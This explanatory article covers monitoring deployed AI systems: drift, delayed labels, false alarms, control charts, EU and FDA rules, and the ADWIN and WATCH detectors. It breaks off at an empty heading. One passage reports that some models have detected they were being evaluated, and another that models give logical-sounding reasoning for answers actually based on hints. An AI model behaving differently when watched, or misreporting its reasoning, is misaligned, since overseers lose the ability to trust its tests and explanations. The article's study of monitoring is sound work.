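# Monitoring AI Systems After Deployment: Fixed or Adaptive, Real-Time or Predictive, Automated or Human-Reviewed

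## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system, continuously or at intervals, while it is in real use. The system might be a model that scores card payments for fraud, a hospital tool that estimates which patients will deteriorate, or a chatbot with millions of users. Someone has to notice when it gets worse, when a user uses it to cause harm, or when it fails in a way that testing did not reveal.

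Operators of AI systems track response times, outages and error counts, as operators of ordinary software did long before modern AI. These measures miss many of the problems that arise with a learned model. For example, a fraud model can stay online and return a well-formed score for every payment while its scores get steadily worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls these silent failures because they produce no software error.

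### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) explains why the results carry over only partly to real use. Most tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real interactions. Outputs also vary from run to run, so one good answer to a prompt does not guarantee the next. And some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

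The variation matters because deployed systems are used at large scale. If a model goes badly wrong in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of containing at least one such failure, while a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce about ten daily.

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out that a system's performance may shift after release when someone connects it to a web browser or uses it in a new setting, and that nobody can anticipate every use, such as two AI systems interacting. Much simpler models in medicine have the same problem. *Validation is not enough* explains that researchers usually validate a clinical model on held-out records, on a later period at the same institution, or at a different institution. Each method gives a fair estimate for conditions like those in the test data, but workflows,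 record-keeping habits and information systems keep changing after the model enters routine care.

### The NIST report and its six categories

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of an AI system, or of the components that interact directly with it, once the system is at least partly in operation. This includes both a filter that checks every message and a yearly field study. The definition excludes measurements of how widely people adopt AI or how it affects the economy.

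The team, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 attendees, among them model developers, evaluators and academics. The literature review meanwhile grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and the excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

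- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operational:** does it give consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** are its outputs of high quality, and is it transparent to people?
- **Security:** is it secure against attack and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws, standards and directives?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

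Rao and colleagues found that people in the field agreed monitoring is necessary, but that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary were still "nascent". One participant remarked that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The study collected expert views and did not test any monitoring methods. A later review by Naveed and colleagues also found little formal evaluation. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate the monitoring in live production. Of the 45 unevaluated approaches, 42 come from outside the academic literature, mainly from the websites of monitoring products.

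### What a monitor can read

The easiest signals to collect are a system's inputs and outputs, such as a transaction and its fraud score, or a user's request and the chatbot's reply. For an AI agent, which plans and carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, the record of its actions also matters. Naveed and colleagues observe that a satisfactory final answer can hide invalid tool calls or inefficient loops.

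Some monitors also examine how a model produces its answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and its "internal cognition" among the things a monitor can read. In practice, "internal cognition" means activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Written reasoning is convenient because people can read it, but it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Models have given a logical argument for a choice they had based on a hint, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test always being "B".

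Users also provide feedback through complaints, ratings and corrections, but these are skewed. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to respond. Usage records do not fully make up for this, because a novelist and a criminal can send the same request, and the text may not show which of them sent it.

The last type of signal is outcomes, such as whether the borrower repaid or the patient fell ill. For a system that makes predictions, only outcomes directly show whether the predictions were right, and the other signals are substitutes. For example, if a fraud model suddenly flags twice as many payments, the model may have deteriorated, or fraud may have doubled.

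A company that builds an application on another firm's model usually cannot read the model's activations, and the model's developer may know little about how the application uses the outputs.

### Correct answers that arrive late or never

In machine learning, the correct answer for a case is called its label, or "ground truth". Test data come with labels, but the wait for labels on live data can be long. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, gives delays of days or weeks for card fraud, because the bank must wait for customers to report charges they did not make. The delay is months to years for insurance claims and years for some clinical outcomes. Solozobov calls the interval between decision and label the "blind period".

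Other labels never arrive. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends them money, so it cannot check whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that performance measured only on cases with known answers can therefore be biased. Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right. If doctors treat a patient because a model predicted deterioration, and the patient stays well, the alarm may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Many requests to a chatbot have no agreed correct answer to compare the reply with.

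One partial remedy is to label a small sample and use it to correct an estimate based on many more cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops such a method. A model predicts the missing labels, and the monitor first treats these predictions as true. It then measures how far off they are on the few cases with true labels and corrects for that bias. For example, if the predicted labels imply an error rate of 4% over 100,000 payments, but the true error rate on 500 payments checked by investigators is two percentage points higher than the predicted one, the corrected estimate is 6%. The method has a proven limit on false alarms, but it still needs some true labels from the period being monitored.

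### Two kinds of drift

When labels are missing, a monitor can still check for drift, a change over time, by comparing current data with reference data from a past period when the system worked acceptably. The two main kinds of drift differ in what a monitor can detect.

The distribution of a model's inputs, P(X), may change after deployment, which statisticians call data drift or covariate drift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of a hospital that installs new laboratory instruments, which shift the values that reach the model. Such changes are common. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 later visits. They found substantial drift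 between the training and test data, and further drift within the six-year test period.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, written P(Y|X), the probability of an answer Y given the input X. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancers, gives an example from chest X-rays. Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled certain patchy, hazy patterns as bacterial pneumonia. After 2020, the same patterns could mean COVID-19, but a model trained on the old labels will still classify them as bacterial pneumonia.

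A monitor without labels can detect data drift, but not concept drift that leaves the input distribution unchanged. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 online payments, injecting drift artificially and withholding the labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators caught every instance of data drift and mixed drift, but no pure concept drift. Better tuning would not have helped, because the change left no trace in the data the indicators measured. Fraudsters exploit this when they change their methods but keep their payments statistically similar to honest ones.

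False alarms are also common. Inputs may shift without doing harm, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes existing drift detectors for raising alarms on such shifts.

In practice, teams mostly monitor the kind of drift that is easy to see. Only two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review describe monitoring concept drift in production. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 papers that was not restricted to production, found that concept drift was the second most monitored aspect of model behaviour. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, since the earlier review counted some methods that only compare distributions. Still, many of the techniques do not seem to have moved from research into production.

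### False alarms when harm is rare

Two rates describe how often a monitor errs. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it does not flag. When harmful cases are rare, both rates can be low even if nearly all of the monitor's alarms are false.

Take an assistant that has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones, a miss rate of 5%, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day the counts are these:

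| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1,009.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 998,990 | 998,990.5 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 1,010 alarms, 9.5 are real, which is fewer than one in 100. This is because the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful, is so low. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless conversations produces far more false alarms than real ones.

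A better catch rate hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor caught all ten harmful conversations, that share would still be just under 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations. This is why the Singapore Consensus emphasizes finding risky users "with a low false positive rate", which is another term for the false alarm rate.

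The share of alarms that are real is also an unreliable measure of the monitor's quality. It would rise to the same 9% if harmful conversations became ten times as common and the monitor did not change. Prati and de Faria raise this problem for accuracy and several other standard measures, which change with the proportion of each class even when the model separates the classes as well as before. They recommend tracking the catch rate and the share of harmless cases correctly passed separately.

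That advice is hard to follow for missed cases. In the example, one harmful conversation goes unflagged every two days on average, among nearly a million unflagged conversations a day. Reviewers sampling those conversations at random would have to read about two million, on average, to find one harmful one. A miss rate of 5% therefore usually comes from a test set of harmful examples that somebody wrote or collected, and it may not hold for the harm that real users cause.

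False alarms also take up people's time. Reading 1,010 alarms at three minutes each takes about 50 hours of work every day. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, and respondents complained of alert fatigue and difficulty setting alarm thresholds.

Some monitors test a whole day's data at once, as factory control charts do. Their false alarm rate is the share of uneventful days on which they raise an alarm. A daily drift test with a rate of 1% will raise three or four false alarms a year. An operator who runs a hundred such tests, one for each input variable and all independent, should expect about one false alarm a day.

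### Three design choices

A monitor can be fixed or adaptive. In fixed monitoring, people set the metrics, reference data and alarm thresholds in advance and change them only by a documented decision. An adaptive monitor updates its own reference data, thresholds or detectors as new data arrives. For the assistant, a fixed rule might flag every conversation with a risk score above 0.9, while an adaptive one might reset that threshold each week based on recent traffic.

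Real-time monitoring checks an input, output or action as it happens, early enough to stop it or respond at once. Predictive monitoring estimates the chance of a future failure.

A person or a machine must then act on the result. Under automated review, a machine judges a case and acts on its own, for example by blocking a reply. Under recommender-assisted review, the machine selects or ranks cases, or proposes a verdict, and a person decides. Many organisations use both, at different stages. Naveed and colleagues found that software mostly handles detection and alerting, while people still choose the metrics and investigate the causes.

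"Real-time" and "predictive" describe different properties of a monitoring check, though people often present them as alternatives. "Real-time" describes how fast a check runs, and its opposite is a scheduled check, such as a nightly report. "Predictive" describes what the check estimates. For example, a filter can block a dangerous reply in real time without predicting anything, and a forecast of when a fraud model will need retraining may run only once a month.

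A single monitor can be both real-time and predictive. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a simulated system that blocked requests from a minority group more and more often as it tuned its own thresholds. A monitor that ran continuously and projected the trend gave warning 108 operations before a statistical test of the current gap would have fired. The simulated decline was linear, which is about the easiest case to project, so the result shows that the combination can work but is little guide to how much warning to expect in a real system.

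How often to check a deployed system remains an open question. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends choosing between real-time, periodic and event-triggered monitoring based on the system's risk and architecture, with closer attention to riskier systems. Participants in the NIST workshops had not settled whether monitoring should depend on risk level or on the particular use. They also asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They did not agree on the balance between automated monitoring and monitoring that people validate. Attendees named the cost of keeping a person in the loop as an obstacle, and some asked how human annotation should work alongside a language model acting as the judge.

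## The case for rules fixed in advance

Before a bank deploys a card-fraud model, it can write down a rule for monitoring it. Each week, the bank will check a sample of payments, measure the share the model got wrong, treat 5.0% as normal, and investigate if the share passes a stated limit. Medical-device regulators, quality-control statisticians and auditors would like most monitoring to work this way. They accept that the rule will sometimes turn out to be a poor one, but they prefer it because a fixed metric, baseline and threshold let people outside the bank tell whether the model is doing as well as it did last year.

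One argument for fixed rules is that people under pressure can find reasons to discount bad results. Suppose the error rate is 5.6% for a quarter. The team running the model finds that a new group of online merchants accounts for most of the extra errors and drops them from the metric, which lowers the rate to 5.1%. The team's explanation may well be right, but the merchants' customers are still getting wrong decisions, and a team that wants to keep its model running can nearly always find some group to leave out. If the bank set the metric and the limit in advance, the alarm still goes off, and the team has to argue for the exclusion afterwards and on the record.

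Fixed rules also have a statistical advantage, because a threshold that someone picks after looking at the data has no known false alarm rate. Even when nothing has changed, seven weeks in a row on the same side of the average turn up by chance about once every 127 weeks, so seven weeks above the average can look like a decline when there is none. Engineers who choose among several such patterns after seeing the chart will spend much of their time investigating random variation. Even when operators choose the patterns in advance, adding more can make false alarms much more frequent. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives this warning about the Western Electric rules, a standard set of extra patterns that catch small changes sooner.

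### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart devised the first control charts at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s to monitor manufactured parts. The operator first collects reference data and calculates the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically fall from the mean. The operator then compares each new value with fixed limits, and a value more than three standard deviations from the mean raises an alarm.

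Suppose the bank's model has a mean weekly error rate of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about that much variation if the bank checked a random sample of 1,900 payments a week. The limits are 3.5% and 6.5%. The lower limit is useful because a sudden fall in errors may mean that the process for labelling payments has broken. If the weekly values follow a normal distribution, they fall outside the limits 0.27% of the time when nothing is wrong, so the chart gives a false alarm every 370 weeks on average, or about once in seven years.

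The chart is slow to catch small, lasting changes. If the error rate rises to 5.5% and stays there, the upper limit is still two standard deviations above the new mean, so only about 2.3% of weeks will exceed it. The average wait for an alarm is 44 weeks. At 100,000 payments a week, the model would make about 22,000 extra errors in that time.

### The cumulative sum chart

A Shewhart chart ignores every week except the latest one. The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Each week the operator works out z, the deviation from the baseline in standard deviations, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and adds the result to a running total that can never go below zero:

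S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. To watch for falls as well, the operator keeps a second total with the sign of z reversed. Here is an invented run of twelve weeks in which the true error rate rises from 5.0% to 5.5% at the start of week 5:

| Week | Error rate | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.4 | 0 |
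| 2 | 4.7% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4.8% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 5.3% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 5.9% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5.2% | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 5.7% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 5.1% | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 6.0% | 2.0 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes in week 12, eight weeks after the rise began. No single week came near the Shewhart limit of 6.5%.

In healthy weeks z averages zero, so the total tends to lose 0.5 a week and keeps returning to zero. After the rise z averages 1, so the total gains about 0.5 a week and needs about ten weeks to reach 5. A numerical calculation in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives averages of 10.4 weeks to detect the rise and 465 weeks between false alarms. In this example, the cumulative sum chart therefore detects the rise sooner than the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms.

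That does not hold for every size of change. The figures below come from the textbook chapter, except those for the smallest rise, which come from the statistics software company JMP. They are average numbers of weeks until an alarm, for charts that watch for both rises and falls:

| New error rate | Rise in standard deviations | Shewhart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
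| 5.125% | 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 5.25% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 5.5% | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 6.0% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 6.5% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 7.0% | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The Shewhart chart catches large jumps slightly faster, so operators often run both charts. Checking more cases also shortens the delay. If operators check 7,600 payments a week instead of 1,900, the standard deviation halves to 0.25 points, and a rise to 5.5% equals two standard deviations. The Shewhart chart then takes about six weeks to catch the rise, and the cumulative sum chart takes about four.

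The allowance k determines which changes the chart detects best. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, advises setting k to half the change one wants to detect. If weekly results are normally distributed, the logarithm of the ratio of a result z's likelihood after a rise of δ standard deviations to its likelihood before the rise is δ(z − δ/2). Adding up z − δ/2 each week, as the chart does when k = δ/2, therefore adds up the evidence that the rise has happened, and the floor at zero discards evidence from before it began. Among all charts with the same average time to a false alarm, this chart has the shortest average delay in detecting a rise of exactly δ.

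An alarm from this chart also helps estimate when the error rate changed and what its new level is. The total was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the change started in week 5, and the average error rate since then, 5.6%, is an estimate of the new level. Such estimates are rough. In the textbook's simulated series, the total happened to leave zero six observations before the real change, and the estimate of the new level was too low.

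After the bank repairs or replaces the model, it can make the chart more sensitive for a while, in case the repair did not work, by restarting the total at h/2 instead of zero. If the error rate is still 5.5%, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 weeks to about 6.4, while the time between false alarms shortens only from 465 weeks to 430.

All these numbers are correct only if weekly values are independent and normally distributed and the operator knows the baseline exactly. Some newer tests, such as conformal test martingales, don't require a normal distribution. Real baselines are estimates. If the bank calculates its mean from 16 weeks of data, the standard error is 0.125 points, a quarter of a standard deviation. If the true rate is that far from the baseline, the cumulative sum chart will raise a false alarm every 139 weeks on average instead of every 465. Seasonal patterns such as holiday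 shopping cause more false alarms because bad weeks then come in clusters. The delays are also counted from when the labels arrive, so if customers take two months to report a fraudulent charge, each delay is nearly nine weeks longer.

### What an outsider can check

An auditor who has the weekly error rates and four numbers (5.0, 0.5, k and h) can redo the calculation in a spreadsheet, without access to the model, and confirm that the alarm was due in week 12. If the bank reported it in week 20, or never, the auditor will see that. To check an adaptive monitor in the same way, the auditor would need its thresholds and reference data as they stood in each of those weeks, and the operator may not have kept them.

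Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that regulation depends on this kind of checking, because a requirement that nobody can check will not protect anyone. They examined two lists of requirements for governments that buy or use AI to see which ones experts could verify with current methods. Monitoring did fairly well. They write that once someone has specified a metric, it is relatively easy to check whether a system's outputs stay within set values.

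The requirements they examined show what auditors ask for in practice. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal bodies to monitor the outcomes of their systems on a schedule and to publish information on how well the systems meet their objectives. The World Economic Forum's guidelines call for a log covering everything from modelling and training to use, so that an auditor can trace a result back. Organisations seeking private certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, must also have documented monitoring processes, according to *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026).

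Redoing the arithmetic does not prove that the bank did its weekly counts honestly. A bank that decides disputed cases in its model's favour will have a flat chart, so the auditor also has to check a sample of the labelled payments. People also tend to work to a known limit. A team that is only required to stay under 6.5% has little reason to reduce a rate of 6.0%. A cumulative sum chart helps because it would raise an alarm at 6.0% within about four weeks, but it does not detect harms that the metric leaves out. Shen and colleagues warn that an adversary may game any given set of metrics, and that methods for detecting anomalies still depend on someone specifying what counts as one.

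### Fixed test sets for new versions

Control charts track one system over time. When a developer replaces the model, it matters how the new version compares with the old one. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, advises health services to validate new versions of an AI system on a fixed test dataset.

If version 1 scored 91% on last year's cases and version 2 scores 93% on this year's, the new model may be better or the new cases may be easier. Running both versions on the same cases rules out easier cases as the explanation.

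Testing both versions on the same cases also reduces noise. Suppose version 1 gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and version 2 gets 45 wrong. If each version were tested on its own random sample of 1,000, the difference of five errors would have a standard error of about 9.5. If both were tested on the same 1,000 cases, and one version was right and the other wrong on only 25 of them, the standard error would be about 5. The difference is still too small to show that version 2 is better, but halving the standard error makes it possible to detect a real improvement with far fewer cases.

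A fixed test set becomes less useful over time, because developers who try many versions and keep whichever scores best will gradually pick models that suit those particular cases, and because the patient population changes. The Norwegian advice is for services to update the dataset when needed, and to validate the system periodically against clinical data and compare its predictions with patient outcomes. A service that changes its test set can run the current model on both the old and new sets, so that later scores remain comparable with earlier ones.

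### How law and guidance write the rules down

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale, following a written plan. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as hiring and education, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The Act defines post-market monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from a system's use to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must draw up the plan as part of their technical documentation before they put the system on the market, so an authority can compare what a provider promised with what it did.

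The plan's contents are mostly up to the provider. The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that requirement in July 2026, partly to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The law therefore requires a written plan but does not specify a metric, baseline or threshold, so the providers of two hiring tools could both comply with plans whose rules nobody can compare. Legislators would struggle to be more specific while validated methods are still as scarce as the NIST report found.

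Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* records Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the July amendments postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. While the change was still a proposal, the Commission explained in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, and duties elsewhere in the Act that attach to such systems have no practical effect. In practice, the monitoring duty therefore begins in December 2027 at the earliest, three months after the deadline for the template. The duty will mostly not cover systems already on the market by then unless the provider significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities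 must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 73, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, is a separate duty.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the idea of fixed rules to changes in the model itself. A manufacturer that wants to modify a medical device significantly may have to submit a new marketing application, which works poorly for AI because developers expect to retrain their models. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA first issued its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for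 a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes three parts of such a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the maker of a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate might commit to retraining it twice a year on records from new hospitals. The same conditions would apply to every release: the retrained version would have to catch at least 85% of deteriorating patients in a fixed test set, with no more false alarms than before.

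The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism. A change after release counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Providers in both places therefore have a reason to say early what they intend to change.

### When the rules go stale

The obvious objection is that a fixed rule doesn't adjust when conditions change. Suppose the bank expands into a country where fraud is harder to recognise, and even a well-functioning model now has an error rate of 5.5%. If the cumulative sum chart still uses the old baseline, it will keep raising an alarm about every ten weeks, and staff will learn to ignore it.

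Defenders of fixed rules reply that "fixed" means fixed until someone approves a change. The bank can write down why the old baseline no longer applies, have someone other than the model's owner approve a new one, run both for a few weeks, and keep the old chart on file. An outsider can then see when the bank moved the baseline, by how much and on whose authority. A monitor that keeps recalculating its baseline may instead adjust to a slow decline without anyone having decided to accept it. Regulators revise their rules in a similar way. Canada's directive, in force since 2019, had gone through three reviews by 2023, and the government amended it in 2021 and 2023 as a result.

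The reply works well for rules that have become too strict, because constant alarms force someone to review them, but it is weaker for rules that have become too lax. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the error rate drops to 4.0%, but nobody updates the baseline of 5.0%. The chart for rises stays at zero nearly all the time. If errors later climb back to 5.0%, a quarter more than before, that still counts as normal on the chart. A second total for falls would have flagged the improvement, but the bank may not keep one, or may dismiss its alarm as good news. A documented process therefore needs scheduled reviews and a fresh baseline with every new version of the model, since a rule that is too lax may never raise the alarm that would prompt someone to revise it.

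## The case for rules that adapt

A fixed rule reflects what people knew at its last review, but the data reaching a deployed system can change many times before the next one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that evidence of a system's reliability goes out of date when its model, the documents it searches or the tools it uses change. Supporters of adaptive monitoring conclude that the monitor has to change as well, and faster than people can approve each revision.

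A monitor that compares new data with a fixed set of old data tends to keep raising alarms after a harmless change. Suppose the bank compares the average of each week's 100,000 payments with the average from two years ago, and rising prices have since moved it by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. With that many payments, the difference is more than six standard errors, so the test raises an alarm every week, even though the fraud model may be working as well as ever. If staff widen the limits to stop these alarms, the test will also miss harmful changes of the same size.

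Misuse is a further reason to adapt. Unlike rising prices, which are not a response to a fraud model, methods of misuse change because someone has started blocking the old ones. The better a detector works, the more reason people who misuse the system have to try something that is not in its training data.

### Adaptive windows

The designer of a monitor that compares the present with the recent past must choose how much past data to keep. Averages over a short window register change quickly but are noisy, and lengthening the window makes them steadier but slower to react. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, an algorithm that adjusts the window's length to the data. ADWIN adds each new value to the window, then looks for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would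 explain. If it finds one, it reports drift and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. The operator sets only the sensitivity, and Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on both false alarms and misses.

ADWIN would update both of the bank's outdated baselines. After the expansion abroad, it would typically raise one alarm, drop the older data and treat an error rate of 5.5% as normal. After the retraining that cut the rate to 4.0%, it would drop the data from the older, worse weeks and so detect a later climb back to 5.0%. Nobody has to approve either new baseline, but for the same reason a slow decline might go unchallenged.

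Detectors of this type usually track the error rate, so they need true labels, which are costly, as *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes. But ADWIN accepts any series of numbers, so an operator without labels could use it to track the model's uncertainty about each answer.

### Evidence as winnings

ADWIN detects a change in one average. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of the same name, designed to tolerate mild changes in the inputs, catch harmful changes quickly and help identify their cause. The monitor needs the true answer for each case and works by betting that something has changed.

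A hospital model might predict how many days each patient will stay. Once a patient goes home, WATCH gives the case a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual it is. The score can simply be the size of the prediction error, so a patient who was predicted to stay four days but stayed nine gets a score of 5.

WATCH then turns the score into a conformal p-value, which is the share of all cases, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new case. A random draw settles ties. If there are 99 past cases and only one has a higher score than the new case, the p-value lies between 0.01 and 0.02. As long as nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors.

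The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against that even spread. Before each p-value p arrives, it chooses a number e, which can be −1, 0 or 1, and afterwards it multiplies its stake by

h(p) = 1 + e(p − 0.5)

With e = −1, it bets on small p-values, which come from unusually large errors. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48, one of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. With e = 1, it bets on unusually small errors, and with e = 0, it places no bet. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the multiplier h(p) averages exactly 1 for every choice of e. The game is then fair and no strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence that something has changed.

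Suppose the model starts making much larger errors and twelve p-values of 0.02 arrive in a row. With e = −1, the stake reaches about 75 after eleven cases and 1.48¹², or about 110, after twelve, so a monitor with an alarm threshold of 100 raises the alarm at the twelfth case. Real changes are rarely this large. If errors only moved into the upper half of their old range, so that p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the stake would typically take a little over 20 cases to reach 100.

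When nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches a threshold c is at most 1/c. This is like a gambler who brings 1 unit to a fair game and leaves on reaching 100. Because the game is fair, gamblers can't leave with more than 1 unit on average, and if more than 1% of them reached 100, the average would be higher. This limit holds however long the monitor runs. A control chart has no such limit and will give a false alarm sooner or later.

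Statisticians call the running stake a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

Although the game is fair on average, a monitor that always played e = −1 would typically lose about 4% of its stake per case while nothing was wrong. After 100 such cases it would have about a hundredth of its starting stake left, and that remainder would have to grow nearly 10,000-fold after a real change to trigger an alarm. WATCH therefore divides its stake among five strategies that move money between the three bets at different speeds. One strategy always spreads its money evenly, so it neither wins nor loses, and WATCH's total never falls below a fifth of the starting stake.

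Prinster and colleagues also offer a faster version with a weaker guarantee. It adds up the growth of the stake since each possible starting point, so a change after a long quiet period counts in full. On average, at least c cases pass before a false alarm, which is the same type of guarantee as a control chart provides.

### Absorbing a change in the inputs

As described so far, the monitor would also raise an alarm when the mix of patients changes. Say the hospital's reference data cover 1,000 patients, 200 of them under 40. The model was wrong by five days or more for two of the younger patients and 48 of the older ones, or 5.0% overall. A new clinic then opens, and the share of patients under 40 rises to 60%. If the model is as accurate as before for each age group, it will now be wrong by five days or more in only 3.0% of cases. Most p-values calculated from the old reference data will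 then be too high. Bets on large p-values start to win, and the monitor eventually raises an alarm because the patients have become easier to predict.

WATCH corrects for this by reweighting the past cases to resemble present ones. The share of under-40s has tripled from 20% to 60%, so each past patient under 40 counts three times, and each older one counts half. The weighted share of large errors is then (3 × 2 + 0.5 × 48) / (3 × 200 + 0.5 × 800), or 3.0%, which is correct for the new mix. With many input variables, the weights can't be read from a table like this, so WATCH estimates them by training a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones.

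If the past data include almost no patients like the new ones, there is nothing to reweight. WATCH is designed to assign the lowest p-value the data allow in that case, which triggers the alarm sooner.

A second betting test runs alongside the first and looks only at the inputs. It scores each case by how far it lies from its nearest neighbours in the data. When this test crosses a set threshold, reweighting begins. Reading the two tests together gives a first idea of the cause:

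| Main test | Inputs-only test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Change found | A mild change in the inputs, which reweighting has absorbed |
| Alarm | Change found | A change in the inputs too extreme to absorb |
| Alarm | No change found | Concept drift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate these cases with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The first row corresponds to an influx of young adults, whom the training data cover well. The second corresponds to patients much older than those in the training data, and the third to a new microbe that is especially severe in children. Staff can misdiagnose the model's problem if two changes coincide. If the new microbe appeared just as the hospital began admitting older patients, both tests would respond, and staff following the table would look for the fault in the inputs.

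### How WATCH performed

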